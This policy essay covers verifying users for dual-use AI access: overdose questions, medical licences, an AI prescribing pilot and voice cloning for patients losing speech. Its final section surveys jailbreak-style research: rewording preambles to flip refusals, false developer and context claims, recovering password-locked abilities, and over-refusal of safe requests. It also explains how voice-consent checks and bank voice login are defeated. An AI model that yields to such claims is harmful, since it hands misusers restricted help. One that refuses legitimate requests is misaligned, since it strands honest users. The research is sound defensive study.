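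Questions about lethal doses are dual-use, like questions about pathogens, but the person most at risk is usually the one asking or someone in the same house. The harm is far smaller than that of an epidemic, but dangerous requests are much more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share must be much higher among people who ask about lethal doses.

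Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 helped clinicians by narrowing the ban for everyone, so nobody had to prove who they were. The update still left toxicology to the weaker fallback model, which can probably answer most questions about treating a poisoned patient because textbooks cover the treatment for common poisons.

### Checking a medical licence

A licence is in some ways an ideal credential. A regulator issues it, the public can usually look it up, and the holder can lose it for misconduct, so a doctor who lies risks more than an anonymous user does.

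American clinicians usually also have a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number for billing and records. Websites often ask for it because they can check it automatically against a free public registry, but anyone can copy a real doctor's number from that registry. The number does not prove that its holder has a current licence either, and many hospital nurses have never needed an identifier. A serious check would also match the applicant's photo ID to the name and confirm the licence with the state board. It would have to repeat the licence check, because boards can suspend licences.

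OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, used this number in 2025 to give US health professionals free, unlimited use. This check decides who gets the service for free, so a mistake costs the company little. An AI provider would need stronger proof before giving a user information it considered dangerous.

OpenAI's biology program offers hospitals another route, since its approved uses include clinical work. However, it checks only the institution, which must then control its own staff. A large hospital can do that well because it already knows who its nurses are and cancels their logins when they leave. A family doctor with one receptionist would struggle to meet the program's terms on insider threats.

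The best place to check a clinician's licence may be the employer's login system, with the AI company checking only the employer. This approach leaves out clinicians in small practices and fails when a doctor uses a personal phone.

Even a perfect check can't show a clinician's state of mind. Doctors and nurses can be suicidal, and some misuse the drugs they prescribe. A verified user who asks how much of a sedative would be fatal might still need help.

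### Answering patients and carers too

Most people who ask about dangerous doses or drug combinations have no medical licence to show. A daughter finds that her father, who has dementia, has taken his heart tablets twice. A parent sees a toddler holding an open bottle of pills. Someone who uses heroin wants to know whether it is dangerous to take it with a prescribed sedative. They need an answer at least as urgently as a doctor does and have fewer places to get one.

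In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an AI model about an overdose of a common painkiller. Of these, 150 are clinicians, 840 are worried patients and relatives, and 10 are thinking of suicide. If the provider blocks the subject but makes an exception for licensed clinicians, the exception helps at most the 150 clinicians, who could also have asked a colleague, and the 840 patients and relatives are still blocked.

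Poison control centres, by contrast, have long advised callers without asking them to prove anything. In the US, anyone can phone one free of charge at any hour. The staff ask what the person took and when, and tell the caller what to do. Medicine packets also show the maximum dose. Under the break-even rule, H is low for most of this information because an attacker, or a person in crisis, can already find it.

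Withholding the information may still sometimes help. In 1998 the UK limited the number of paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack, though anyone could still go to a second shop. Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013), writing in the *BMJ*, estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent were 43% lower in England and Wales over the next 11 years than they would otherwise have been. Suicidal crises are often short, so a small obstacle can save a life even if a determined person could get round it. Information may not work the same way as tablets, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a block is pointless whenever it is easy to evade.

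A provider can address both points by treating the parts of an answer separately. The daughter needs to know that a double dose may be dangerous, which symptoms to watch for and whom to call now, but not which drugs kill most reliably. A model can give everyone the safety information, ask whether the person is safe, and leave detail about effective methods out of its general answers. Very few clinicians need that detail, and those who do, such as toxicologists, could get it through an institution.

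A licence check is therefore a poor first choice for medical questions. The provider should first narrow the ban for everyone, then use licence checks for the questions that are still banned. A licence is more useful for deciding who may take actions such as prescribing a drug.

### Utah's acne pilot

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Nolla says this is a first in the US. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision.

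Here the exception is for the AI system, which does something the state normally reserves for licensed people. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Physicians supervise it less closely as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
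| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second stage, the patient may already have used the cream when the physician notices a mistake. That delay is acceptable only if most mistakes are mild and reversible, which is a reasonable assumption for acne creams but not for opioids.

The number of prescriptions reviewed also limits what each stage can show. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A sample of 500 is large enough to detect a problem that affects one patient in 50, but it could easily miss a dangerous interaction that affects one in 5,000.

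Weekly samples reveal problems slowly. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in 1% of prescriptions and a physician checks 20 a week. The physician has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a given week, and an 87% chance over ten weeks. The number of patients treated, such as 500, doesn't show whether the system treated them well, so a state that copies this design should say in advance how many errors would bring back the stricter review.

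An AI company could supervise a new clinical product in the same way, since clinicians can see many of its errors and correct them. This kind of supervision would work badly for access to dangerous biological capabilities. If 500 approved scientists used a model without any known misuse, as many as one in 170 future applicants could still be malicious, by the same calculation. The real figure is surely far lower, but a clean record from 500 scientists can't show that. A scientist planning an attack would also have a strong reason to behave well during the months when the provider is watching most closely.

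## Allowing voice cloning for people losing their speech

A patient who wants a synthetic copy of their own voice mainly has to prove that they consent, unlike a biologist studying pathogens. But voice companies usually check consent by listening to the person speak, and these patients are losing their speech.

### How voice banking works

Voice banking means recording a person's speech so that a synthetic version of their voice can speak for them later. *Voice banking*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, recommends recording before speech has changed much, even if the patient has no firm diagnosis yet. This is hard to discuss because some patients don't want to think about losing a voice that still works, while others complain later that nobody told them in time.

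The patient usually reads a list of sentences aloud in a quiet room, wearing a headset microphone. Together the sentences contain all the sounds of the language, and the provider uses the recording to build the voice. If the patient later needs a communication device, a therapist or relative downloads the voice onto it. The patient then types with fingers, a switch or an eye tracker, and the device reads the words aloud. Most providers charge only for the download, so a patient can make the recording early and pay only if they need the voice.

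In message banking, the patient records whole phrases, such as "I love you" or a call to the dog, and the device plays them back unchanged. The recordings sound exactly like the person, including their laughter, but they can't be turned into new sentences. Therapists recommend both message banking and voice cloning.

Recording used to be exhausting. The Walton Centre's *Motor Neurone Disease*, a hospital leaflet last updated in 2021, told patients to expect 600 to 3,500 sentences and at least six to eight hours of recording, spread over weeks or months. Current systems need far less, according to a comparison chart in the MND Association's *Voice banking services* (2025):

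| System | Speech needed | Where the voice runs |
|---|---|---|
| Acapela | 50 phrases, about ten minutes | On the device, offline |
| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences, or two minutes of existing audio | Windows, Apple and Android apps |
| Apple Personal Voice | 150 phrases on older software, 10 on the newest | On Apple devices only |
| ElevenLabs instant clone | 30 seconds of any speech | Online, though saved phrases work offline |
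| ElevenLabs professional clone | At least 10 minutes of any speech | Online, though saved phrases work offline |

The figure of 10 phrases for Apple comes from the company's description of iOS 26, quoted by 9to5Mac, and may not apply to every phone. Karok (2025) reports in *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used*, a post on a forum for blind Apple users, that an iPhone 14 Pro Max still required 150 phrases.

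An ElevenLabs voice stays on the company's servers, so the communication device has to connect to them. The patient creates an API key and pastes it into the device's software. The device sends each typed sentence to ElevenLabs and plays the audio that comes back. Without an internet connection, it can't produce new speech in that voice. Anyone who copies the key could also generate speech in the patient's voice.

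The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs* describes traditional banked voices as monotone and ElevenLabs clones as often indistinguishable from the real person. The foundation is an ElevenLabs partner, but it recommends that people with ALS make both kinds, presumably because only the traditional voice works without an internet connection.

### What a personal voice does for people

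Many people with ALS consider the loss of speech one of the worst parts of the disease, according to *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*. A familiar voice plausibly helps, but few studies have measured how much.

The RCSLT's experts reviewed the subject in about 2020 and found no research on the value of a personal voice in everyday conversation, and no figures comparing it with a device's standard voice. They cited interviews with two users, which suggested that relatives may value the voice more than the patient does. One study reported better quality of life in several patients whose larynxes had been removed, but didn't explain how this was measured.

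More recent work is also small in scale. In *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), the Australian film director Ian Barry describes getting his old voice back through ElevenLabs as restorative. *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer* mentions an unpublished pilot designed to test whether voice cloning was feasible for 30 patients having major mouth surgery in early 2025.

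*Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient* describes another study, which followed 61 patients who were due to lose their larynx to cancer. Repova and colleagues judged 31 unsuitable for recording because their voices were already too poor or they couldn't cooperate well enough. Of the other 30 patients, 18 completed the recordings, less than a third of the original group. They each recorded between 210 and 1,400 sentences. A current system needs less speech, so it would probably lose fewer people to fatigue, but it wouldn't help those whose voices were already damaged and who had no old recordings.

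This evidence is enough for a voice company deciding whether to permit these voices, because the patient is the best judge of the benefit and the risk to others is small. A health service needs better evidence to decide whether to pay for them.

### How a spoken consent check works

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a "voice consent gate". A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the system that will do it. It adds an everyday sentence, such as one about the weather, to capture a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text, and if the text matches, the cloning system starts.

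The new sentence prevents someone from using an old recording. A fraudster may have hours of a politician's speeches, but the politician has never said this sentence. Hugging Face recommends accepting only live microphone audio, so that nobody can upload an edited clip. Microsoft is less strict and lets developers supply the consent recording for its personal voice service as an audio file.

In Hugging Face's demonstration, the system clones the voice from the consent recording, so the person who consents is the person whose voice it copies. A service that builds the voice from other recordings must also check that they and the consent recording came from the same speaker. OpenAI does this for its custom voices and rejects mismatches. It also requires the speaker to read a fixed sentence, beginning "I am the owner of this voice", and rejects any recording that departs from the script.

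Hugging Face acknowledges that a fraudster could defeat its gate by generating the consent sentence with a different cloning tool. OpenAI's fixed sentence makes this slightly easier, since the fraudster can prepare the audio in advance. If the sentence is new each time, the fraudster has to generate the audio during the session, which takes seconds with a good tool.

### Where the check fails

Suppose speech recognition gets 99% of a clear speaker's words right and 80% of a slurred speaker's, with independent errors. If the service requires a perfect transcript of 20 words, the clear speaker passes 82% of the time and the slurred speaker about 1%. If it accepts 15 correct words out of 20, the slurred speaker passes about 80% of the time. The looser rule reduces security only slightly, because a fraudster with old recordings is still very unlikely to have 15 of the right words in the right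 order, and one with a cloning tool would have passed the strict rule anyway.

Patients who can still speak may fail a voice-matching check because they no longer sound like their old recordings. This happened to Marco van Hylckama Vlieg in 2024, when a respiratory virus damaged his voice shortly before he was due to speak at a conference. He uploaded an hour of earlier speech to ElevenLabs, but his current voice didn't match it. The company's moderators approved the clone manually, and he gave his talk. His voice loss was temporary. Patients who can no longer speak can't attempt the check at all.

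If a daughter reads the consent sentence for her father, the words will be correct but the voice won't match his recordings. A system that clones the consent recording would copy the daughter's voice. It would be better to ask the father himself. Most people who can't speak can still type or answer with their eyes, and a therapist could witness the answer. Some diseases that take away speech also affect thinking, and someone else should decide only if the patient no longer can.

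Patients who have already lost their speech, or who have never been able to speak, may use a friend's or relative's voice. The donor is healthy, so they pass the check easily, but they may not have understood what they were agreeing to. OpenAI's consent sentence gives the company permission to create a synthetic voice but doesn't mention that another person will talk with it every day. A woman who donates her voice to her brother should know that he will sound like her on the phone, perhaps for decades. The consent sentence could name him and describe how he will use the voice.

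**Use after death.** A family may want to keep a clone or make one from old videos, but a person who has died can't read a consent sentence. Banked messages raise fewer difficulties because relatives can only replay what the person chose to record, whereas a clone can produce new statements in that person's voice. *Making my voice and owning its future* describes a voice that the company CereProc built for the film critic Roger Ebert in 2010 from his broadcasts. He used it while he was alive, so he could object to anything it got wrong. Providers could ask patients at the time of recording whether anyone may use the voice after their death, and for what.

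### On a phone, through a charity or from a company

Apple avoids much of the consent problem by keeping the processing on the user's own device. Its Personal Voice feature requires the user to read phrases aloud, so nobody can build a voice from someone else's videos. Creating a voice took 15 minutes when the feature launched and now takes less than a minute, according to MacRumors' *iOS 19 Will Improve iPhone Feature That Lets You Preserve Your Voice* (2025) (iOS 19 was later named iOS 26). No company listens to what the user says, so none can ban them for it. ElevenLabs briefly banned Joyce Esser for using the word "arse".

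The drawback of this simplicity is that Personal Voice can't help someone who has already lost their speech, and if a person's speech is slurred, the copy probably will be too. In *Voice Preservation*, her 2024 training slides for the ALS Association, Nilson also warns that the voice works only on Apple devices, few of which support eye tracking. She suggests making a second voice elsewhere and notes that other providers can reuse the Apple recordings.

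ElevenLabs uses charities to decide who qualifies for its free patient program. Leibowitz's *Expanding access* lists these partners by country and disease, including a global partner at University College London that accepts people with any condition affecting the voice. Approved patients get a free, renewable five-year licence, and clinicians can get a free one-year licence to demonstrate the system. ElevenLabs' *Impact Program* page reports over 7,000 clones and a goal of one million.

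The applicant emails medical evidence and the name of a speech therapist or other health professional to the charity, which usually decides within a day or two. The International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026) tells applicants that ElevenLabs never sees these documents. A charity for people with motor neurone disease knows what a genuine diagnosis letter looks like, and patients probably trust it more than a software company.

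Under the same guide, applicants must already have a condition that has permanently changed their speech. Read literally, this excludes the newly diagnosed, who would make the best recordings. Anyone writing such a rule should avoid this drafting mistake. TalkLink, the partner charity in New Zealand, doesn't apply the requirement that way. Its *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026) includes instructions for people whose voices haven't started to change and asks them for proof of diagnosis.

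A charity's approval confirms that the patient is ill, but ElevenLabs itself checks that the voice in the recordings is the patient's. It uses the spoken test first. Patients who can't pass go through manual verification, for which they upload proof of identity, evidence of their condition and a signed consent form to ElevenLabs. The privacy promised to patients who apply through a charity therefore lasts only while they can still speak well enough to pass the test.

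These documents also don't show what the patient sounds like. An old video can help if it shows the patient's face while they talk, because a reviewer can compare the face with the passport photo while listening to the voice. A therapist who knew the patient before the disease progressed could also confirm the voice.

Using a company's servers makes the patient dependent on that company. The free plan allows 500,000 characters a month, or roughly 2,800 words a day, and costs $0.24 per thousand characters beyond that. Few patients will reach the limit, since at ten words a minute they would have to type for more than four and a half hours every day. Patients are more likely to lose their voice because of a lost internet connection, a closed account or a change in the program, so there is good reason to keep an offline voice as well.

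### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI limited access much more tightly. In March 2024 it revealed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, and gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the potential for misuse, particularly in an election year, as the reason. Partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also barred them from building tools that let individuals create their own voices.

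Patients were among the early beneficiaries of voice cloning. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. The doctors could vouch for her and her recording, so the exception depended on their judgement.

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) confirmed that the model was still not widely available. By December 2025, the company was offering broader access to what it now called Custom Voices, according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). But the announcement was about customer support agents and brand voices, and only "eligible customers" could apply, through an account director or the sales team.

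That restriction remains, and OpenAI's current developer guide lists no alternative to the spoken consent sentence. A patient in the same position as the young woman in Rhode Island would probably be unable to meet this requirement. OpenAI may still make private arrangements for hospitals, but patients would not learn this from the guide.

OpenAI does let any developer create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a strong regional accent. This needs no recording or consent, and it could give a patient a more personal voice than a stock one. But a voice made this way can't imitate a particular person. OpenAI also doesn't allow children's voices, so a child who can't speak would have to sound like an adult.

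At the permissive end, xAI's *Custom Voices* tells developers to upload a clip of up to two minutes and start using the voice immediately. The documentation doesn't mention a consent recording. If none is required, xAI would be the easiest service to use both for a patient who has only one old video and for someone impersonating that patient. The feature is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

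The charity route is the best of these approaches for patients who can no longer pass a spoken check, if the company behind it has staff who can approve a voice by hand. Apple's is better for patients who start early.

### A patient with slurred speech and three old videos

Suppose a retired teacher in New Zealand has motor neurone disease. His speech is badly slurred and he never banked his voice. His family has three videos of him, including a speech at a wedding.

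1. His son extracts the sound from the videos and cuts out the music and other people's voices, using free editing software. Four minutes of usable speech remain. ElevenLabs requires ten for a professional clone, so he follows TalkLink's advice and pastes copies of the same audio end to end until the file is long enough. This satisfies the length requirement but gives the system nothing new to learn from, so the family should also ask friends for old voicemails.
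2. The teacher opens a free ElevenLabs account without entering card details. He applies to the patient program, selects TalkLink and emails it his diagnosis letter from the address he used for the account. He then has to return to the ElevenLabs page and click a button to confirm that he has sent the email, or the application won't go through.
3. After TalkLink approves him, he uploads the audio. ElevenLabs offers him the live reading test, which he should skip. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells people who use up their attempts to wait 24 hours or contact support, and advises them to speak in a similar style to their recordings. He can't do that.
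4. He chooses manual verification and uploads his passport, medical evidence and the consent form. If he can't hold a pen, he should ask ElevenLabs beforehand what it accepts as a signature.
5. Once ElevenLabs accepts the documents, it processes the voice. Bridging Voice, an American partner charity, says this typically takes two to four hours. His son then creates an API key and connects the voice to the communication device.

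The system works for him only because his son can edit audio and manage an API key. Someone living alone would need a therapist or charity to do this. Bridging Voice points patients to free help with preparing the audio.

If the clone sounds poor, he could try SpeakUnique, which can work from two minutes of existing audio and sells a "voice repair" service for £250. The MND Association funds that service for eligible patients in Britain. He could also ask his brother to donate a voice. Meanwhile he should record some messages in his present voice, because his family may come to value it even though it is slurred.

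### What the law protects

American laws on voice cloning are mostly meant to stop people from copying singers, actors and politicians without permission. Patients can usually clone their own voices under these laws because they consent to the copying, so the laws did not need to mention disability. Telephone law instead depends on the listener's consent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every person a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. People can sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public knowing that they did not authorize it. They can also sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce voices without permission. The Act exempts uses such as news, criticism and parody, but not assistive technology. Patients don't need an exemption to clone their own voices, because they authorize the copies themselves. After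 a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for at least ten years, so a clone made by the family would normally be lawful if the heirs agree.

The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*), and it went onto the Senate's calendar on 24 June (BillTrack50). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

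The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is to protect property rights in "the voice and visual likeness of individuals". Individuals would control digital replicas of themselves, so a patient could permit a replica of their own voice. The exclusions its sponsors highlight are for speech protected by the First Amendment and for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Their summary mentions overriding only future state laws, so Tennessee's existing law would presumably survive.

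The bill would create more difficulty for people who use donor voices. A licence to use a living person's voice would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. Congress presumably wants to stop record companies from acquiring a singer's voice for life. But a girl who starts using her aunt's donated voice at eight would need a new licence by 18, and the aunt could refuse. An exception for assistive use could let the licence last as long as the recipient needs it.

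A patient's video could also be taken down by mistake. The bill lets people object and have the material restored, but a knowingly false objection could cost at least $25,000, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Patients who object honestly would not be liable, but the amount may scare some of them out of objecting.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to homes "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has consented or an exemption applies (FCC, 2024). The FCC, which regulates telecoms, ruled in February 2024 that cloned voices count as artificial. The agency was targeting scams, as the National Law Review's *FCC Proposes First-of-Their-Kind TCPA Rules for AI-Generated Robocalls and Robotexts* explains. But a patient who phones a neighbour and speaks through a communication device is also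 using an artificial voice, and the Act lets recipients sue for $500 a call. Few neighbours would sue, and a court might well decide that Congress never meant to cover such a call.

Later in 2024, the FCC proposed to exempt calls by people with a speech or hearing disability who use "any technology, including artificial intelligence technologies" designed to help them communicate by phone, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI Generated Calls*. The proposal would explicitly protect assistive use, but it has no force unless the FCC adopts it, so anyone relying on it should check its status first.

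The proposal also comes with the conditions that calls to homes contain no unsolicited advertising and have no commercial purpose, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A piano teacher with ALS who phones a pupil's parents about next month's fees is arguably making a commercial call. EPIC, a privacy group, suggested instead that the definition of "artificial voice" exclude the voices of assistive devices. That wording is better because it would let disabled people make the same calls as everyone else, while other laws would still punish any who commit fraud.

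| Law | Status | Protection for a patient's own clone |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Through its consent rule |
| NO FAKES bill | On the Senate calendar since June 2026 | Through its consent rule, if enacted |
| FCC ruling on AI voices in calls | Issued February 2024 | None; the listener's consent counts |
| FCC disability exemption | Proposed in 2024 | By name, if adopted |

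### Fraud, detectors and banks

The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 shows what a weak consent check permits. Paul Carpenter, a magician who said a political consultant had hired him to make it, told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He didn't need to pose as a patient. Consumer Reports examined six voice cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented.

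A stranger who wants to fake someone's voice therefore has little reason to forge a diagnosis letter and wait for a charity to read it. Under the break-even rule, the patient exception adds little net harm because easier routes exist. It could add more if companies tightened the check for everyone else.

The more plausible abuser is a relative or carer. They may want access to the patient's money, and they may already have the patient's passport, medical letters and home videos, which are all that manual verification requires. A short video call in which the reviewer asks the patient to confirm the request, by typing or with their eyes, would make this abuse harder. The reviewer could also ask the therapist named in the application whether the patient wants the voice.

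Detection tools create the opposite risk of blocking patients. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs' own classifier found an 84% match between a cleaned-up copy of the Biden call audio and the company's technology. A patient's cloned voice comes from the same technology, so a tool of this kind should also flag it, correctly, as synthetic. It would be a mistake to treat every synthetic voice as a fraud, because a call centre that hangs up on all of them will also hang up on patients.

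Banks that identify customers by voice have a related problem. A patient's natural voice may stop matching the sample the bank holds, as van Hylckama Vlieg's stopped matching his recordings, while a clone of the earlier voice may still match. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an ElevenLabs copy of his voice. A thief with the same copy could have done so, and in 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice login. Patients who record their voice for cloning should ask their bank to turn off voice login and agree on another way to prove who they are, before they need a speech device to make that call.

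## Training models to recognise legitimate use

An AI model cannot confirm a user's identity or profession from text alone, because honest and dishonest users can type the same words. When a company vets penetration testers and biologists, the vetting helps them only if its result changes how the system responds to them.

Models respond to context, but often to the wrong parts of it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests that ask for identical actions and differ only in their preamble. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, so an attacker who is refused can rewrite the preamble.

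### Ranking the sources of context

A user's own claim is the weakest source of context because anyone can make it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims on five models, using 50 security tasks. In a line added to the start of the prompt, the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a security team, testing a client's systems or benchmarking AI models. The claims hardly changed how three of the models responded. The lab assignment claim made Claude Opus 5.5 less useful to honest users, because it answered 37% of safe requests instead of 53%. It refused every risky request with or without the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra became easier to misuse with the same claim: it refused 21% of risky requests instead of 55%, and answered no more of the safe ones.

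A business's instructions to a model are harder to fake than a user's claims. A business that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message and which users normally can't edit. The provider knows which account wrote them and can close it. But an attacker can open a business account too, and an honest business may not know who its own users are. Instructions that loosen a restriction are therefore only as reliable as the provider's check on the business. A business needs no proof to tighten a restriction, as when a homework site bans security topics.

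A credential is the sign of legitimate use that is hardest to fake, because someone has checked it outside the conversation and the system gets the result through the user's account. Users can't create one with anything they type, provided the model doesn't accept substitutes.

Some models can be persuaded that a user is their developer. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) claimed to be the developer of five models, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test to tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the prepared answers and accepted the researchers as developers.

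When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral about their permissions afterwards, both answered that the new status unlocked nothing. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't try forbidden requests on those two models. Llama did keep refusing concrete requests for secrets such as access keys. The mistake would matter more in an AI agent that saved its conclusion about the user and later used it to decide which tools the user could control. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity has to come from a component outside the model, and that nothing in the dialogue should change it.

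A genuine credential shows who someone is but not what they intend. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to using the word "verified" for two different checks on an AI agent's actions. One is whether an action stays within a budget, a set of files or a list of tools, which a program can check with certainty. The other is whether the action is what the user legitimately wants, which can only be estimated.

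### Training on the answer instead of the request

A developer can avoid part of the problem by training the model to limit what it says, whoever is asking. OpenAI adopted this approach, called safe-completions, for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why the company moved away from a yes-or-no judgment of each request. They asked OpenAI's older model o3 how to ignite a firework material electrically from a distance. It gave full specifications when they phrased the question as an engineering problem but refused when they wrote "tell me how to", although both versions asked for the same information.

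The new training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the written safety policy for that subject. It chooses between a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. Another model discards examples that break the policy. In the second, the developers train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

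In the second stage the model practises, and two graders score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an example with invented scores, complete instructions for a weapon might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the danger and suggests a safe way to reach the user's goal might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

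Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the refusal model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. OpenAI also hired reviewers, who were not shown its policy, to compare the models on requests about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

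However, partial answers are less safe than they look. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks for *OpenSafeIntent* and tested 20 models on them. General answers to dual-use requests were unsafe 58% of the time, no better than the 52% for direct answers. When the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19% of answers were unsafe. For example, a general explanation of how malware hides can still help someone hide it, while instructions for finding hidden malware mostly help defenders.

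These figures are rough. An AI model did the grading, and in a check against human ratings its harm scores for dual-use answers were off by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. Models may also have reserved their general answers for the riskiest requests, which would exaggerate the gap. But the result is a good reason to train models to change the task instead of just answering vaguely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious, making refusals more constructive without changing which requests are refused.

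Safe-completions work well for a parent whose toddler has opened a bottle of pills, because the parent gets the safety information without having to prove anything. They help a verified penetration tester less, because the training reward doesn't depend on who is asking, so the tester gets the same limited answer as a stranger. A developer could change this by grading safety against a different policy for verified users, so that a working exploit scores 0 for a stranger and 1 for an approved tester.

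### Reasoning over a written policy

Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through the company's written policy before it answers. A policy learned this way is hard to change because the company has to retrain the model, so supplying the policy at the time of use is more flexible. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a template that gives the model the user's request, the policy and the category to focus on. The model must cite the relevant passages, then decide whether to refuse, answer in part or comply. A company could put a different policy into such a template for each access tier and correct a badly drafted exception the same day.

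Models do not apply such policies reliably, at least in older tests. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about databases, giving them the user's role and the tables and columns that role could see. The model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. Refusals were scored with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden questions that were refused. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 when it decided in a single step and 0.88 when a second model checked each query against the policy. Even with that check, the system let through about 14% of the questions it should have refused.

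Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) gave a better balance between refusing correctly and writing correct queries. Every method became less reliable as the policies got longer. The models tested were small or are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues had worked out the correct decisions with an ordinary program that compared each query with the role's permissions. A company that can write such a program should let it make the decision, because a language model can only add mistakes.

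*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports similar errors from an earlier experiment, in which the system put the user's job title in front of each request. A small classifier wrongly granted 18% of unauthorized requests and wrongly denied 6% of authorized ones. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly granted 26% and wrongly denied 20%.

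No simple program can tell whether a request about malware is dangerous, so the model has to make part of the judgment. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a model to judge facts, such as whether a request asks for harmful instructions, and a logic program to apply the written rules to those facts. A company could add the user's access tier, taken from the account system, as another fact. The model could still get a fact wrong, but no argument in the conversation could change the rules.

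*Compliance2LoRA* (2026) offers another way around the problem of long policies by generating a small set of extra weights for whichever safety policies a customer selects.

### Unlocking a capability with a credential

Researchers have also tried to build access control into the model itself. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reveal restricted knowledge only when the prompt contained an assigned key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) shows how to build the training data for this kind of control. Each request appears twice, once with the key and the proper answer, and once with no key and a marker that blocks the answer. *Identity Lock* (2025) uses a similar pair of datasets and notes that the method closely resembles planting a backdoor.

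A text password is a poor credential because an approved user can post it online, and someone who can fine-tune the model may not need it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Greenblatt and colleagues recovered locked abilities in 2024 with a few demonstrations. Models can also refuse honest users who enter the correct password. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) records a case of this with GPT-4o.

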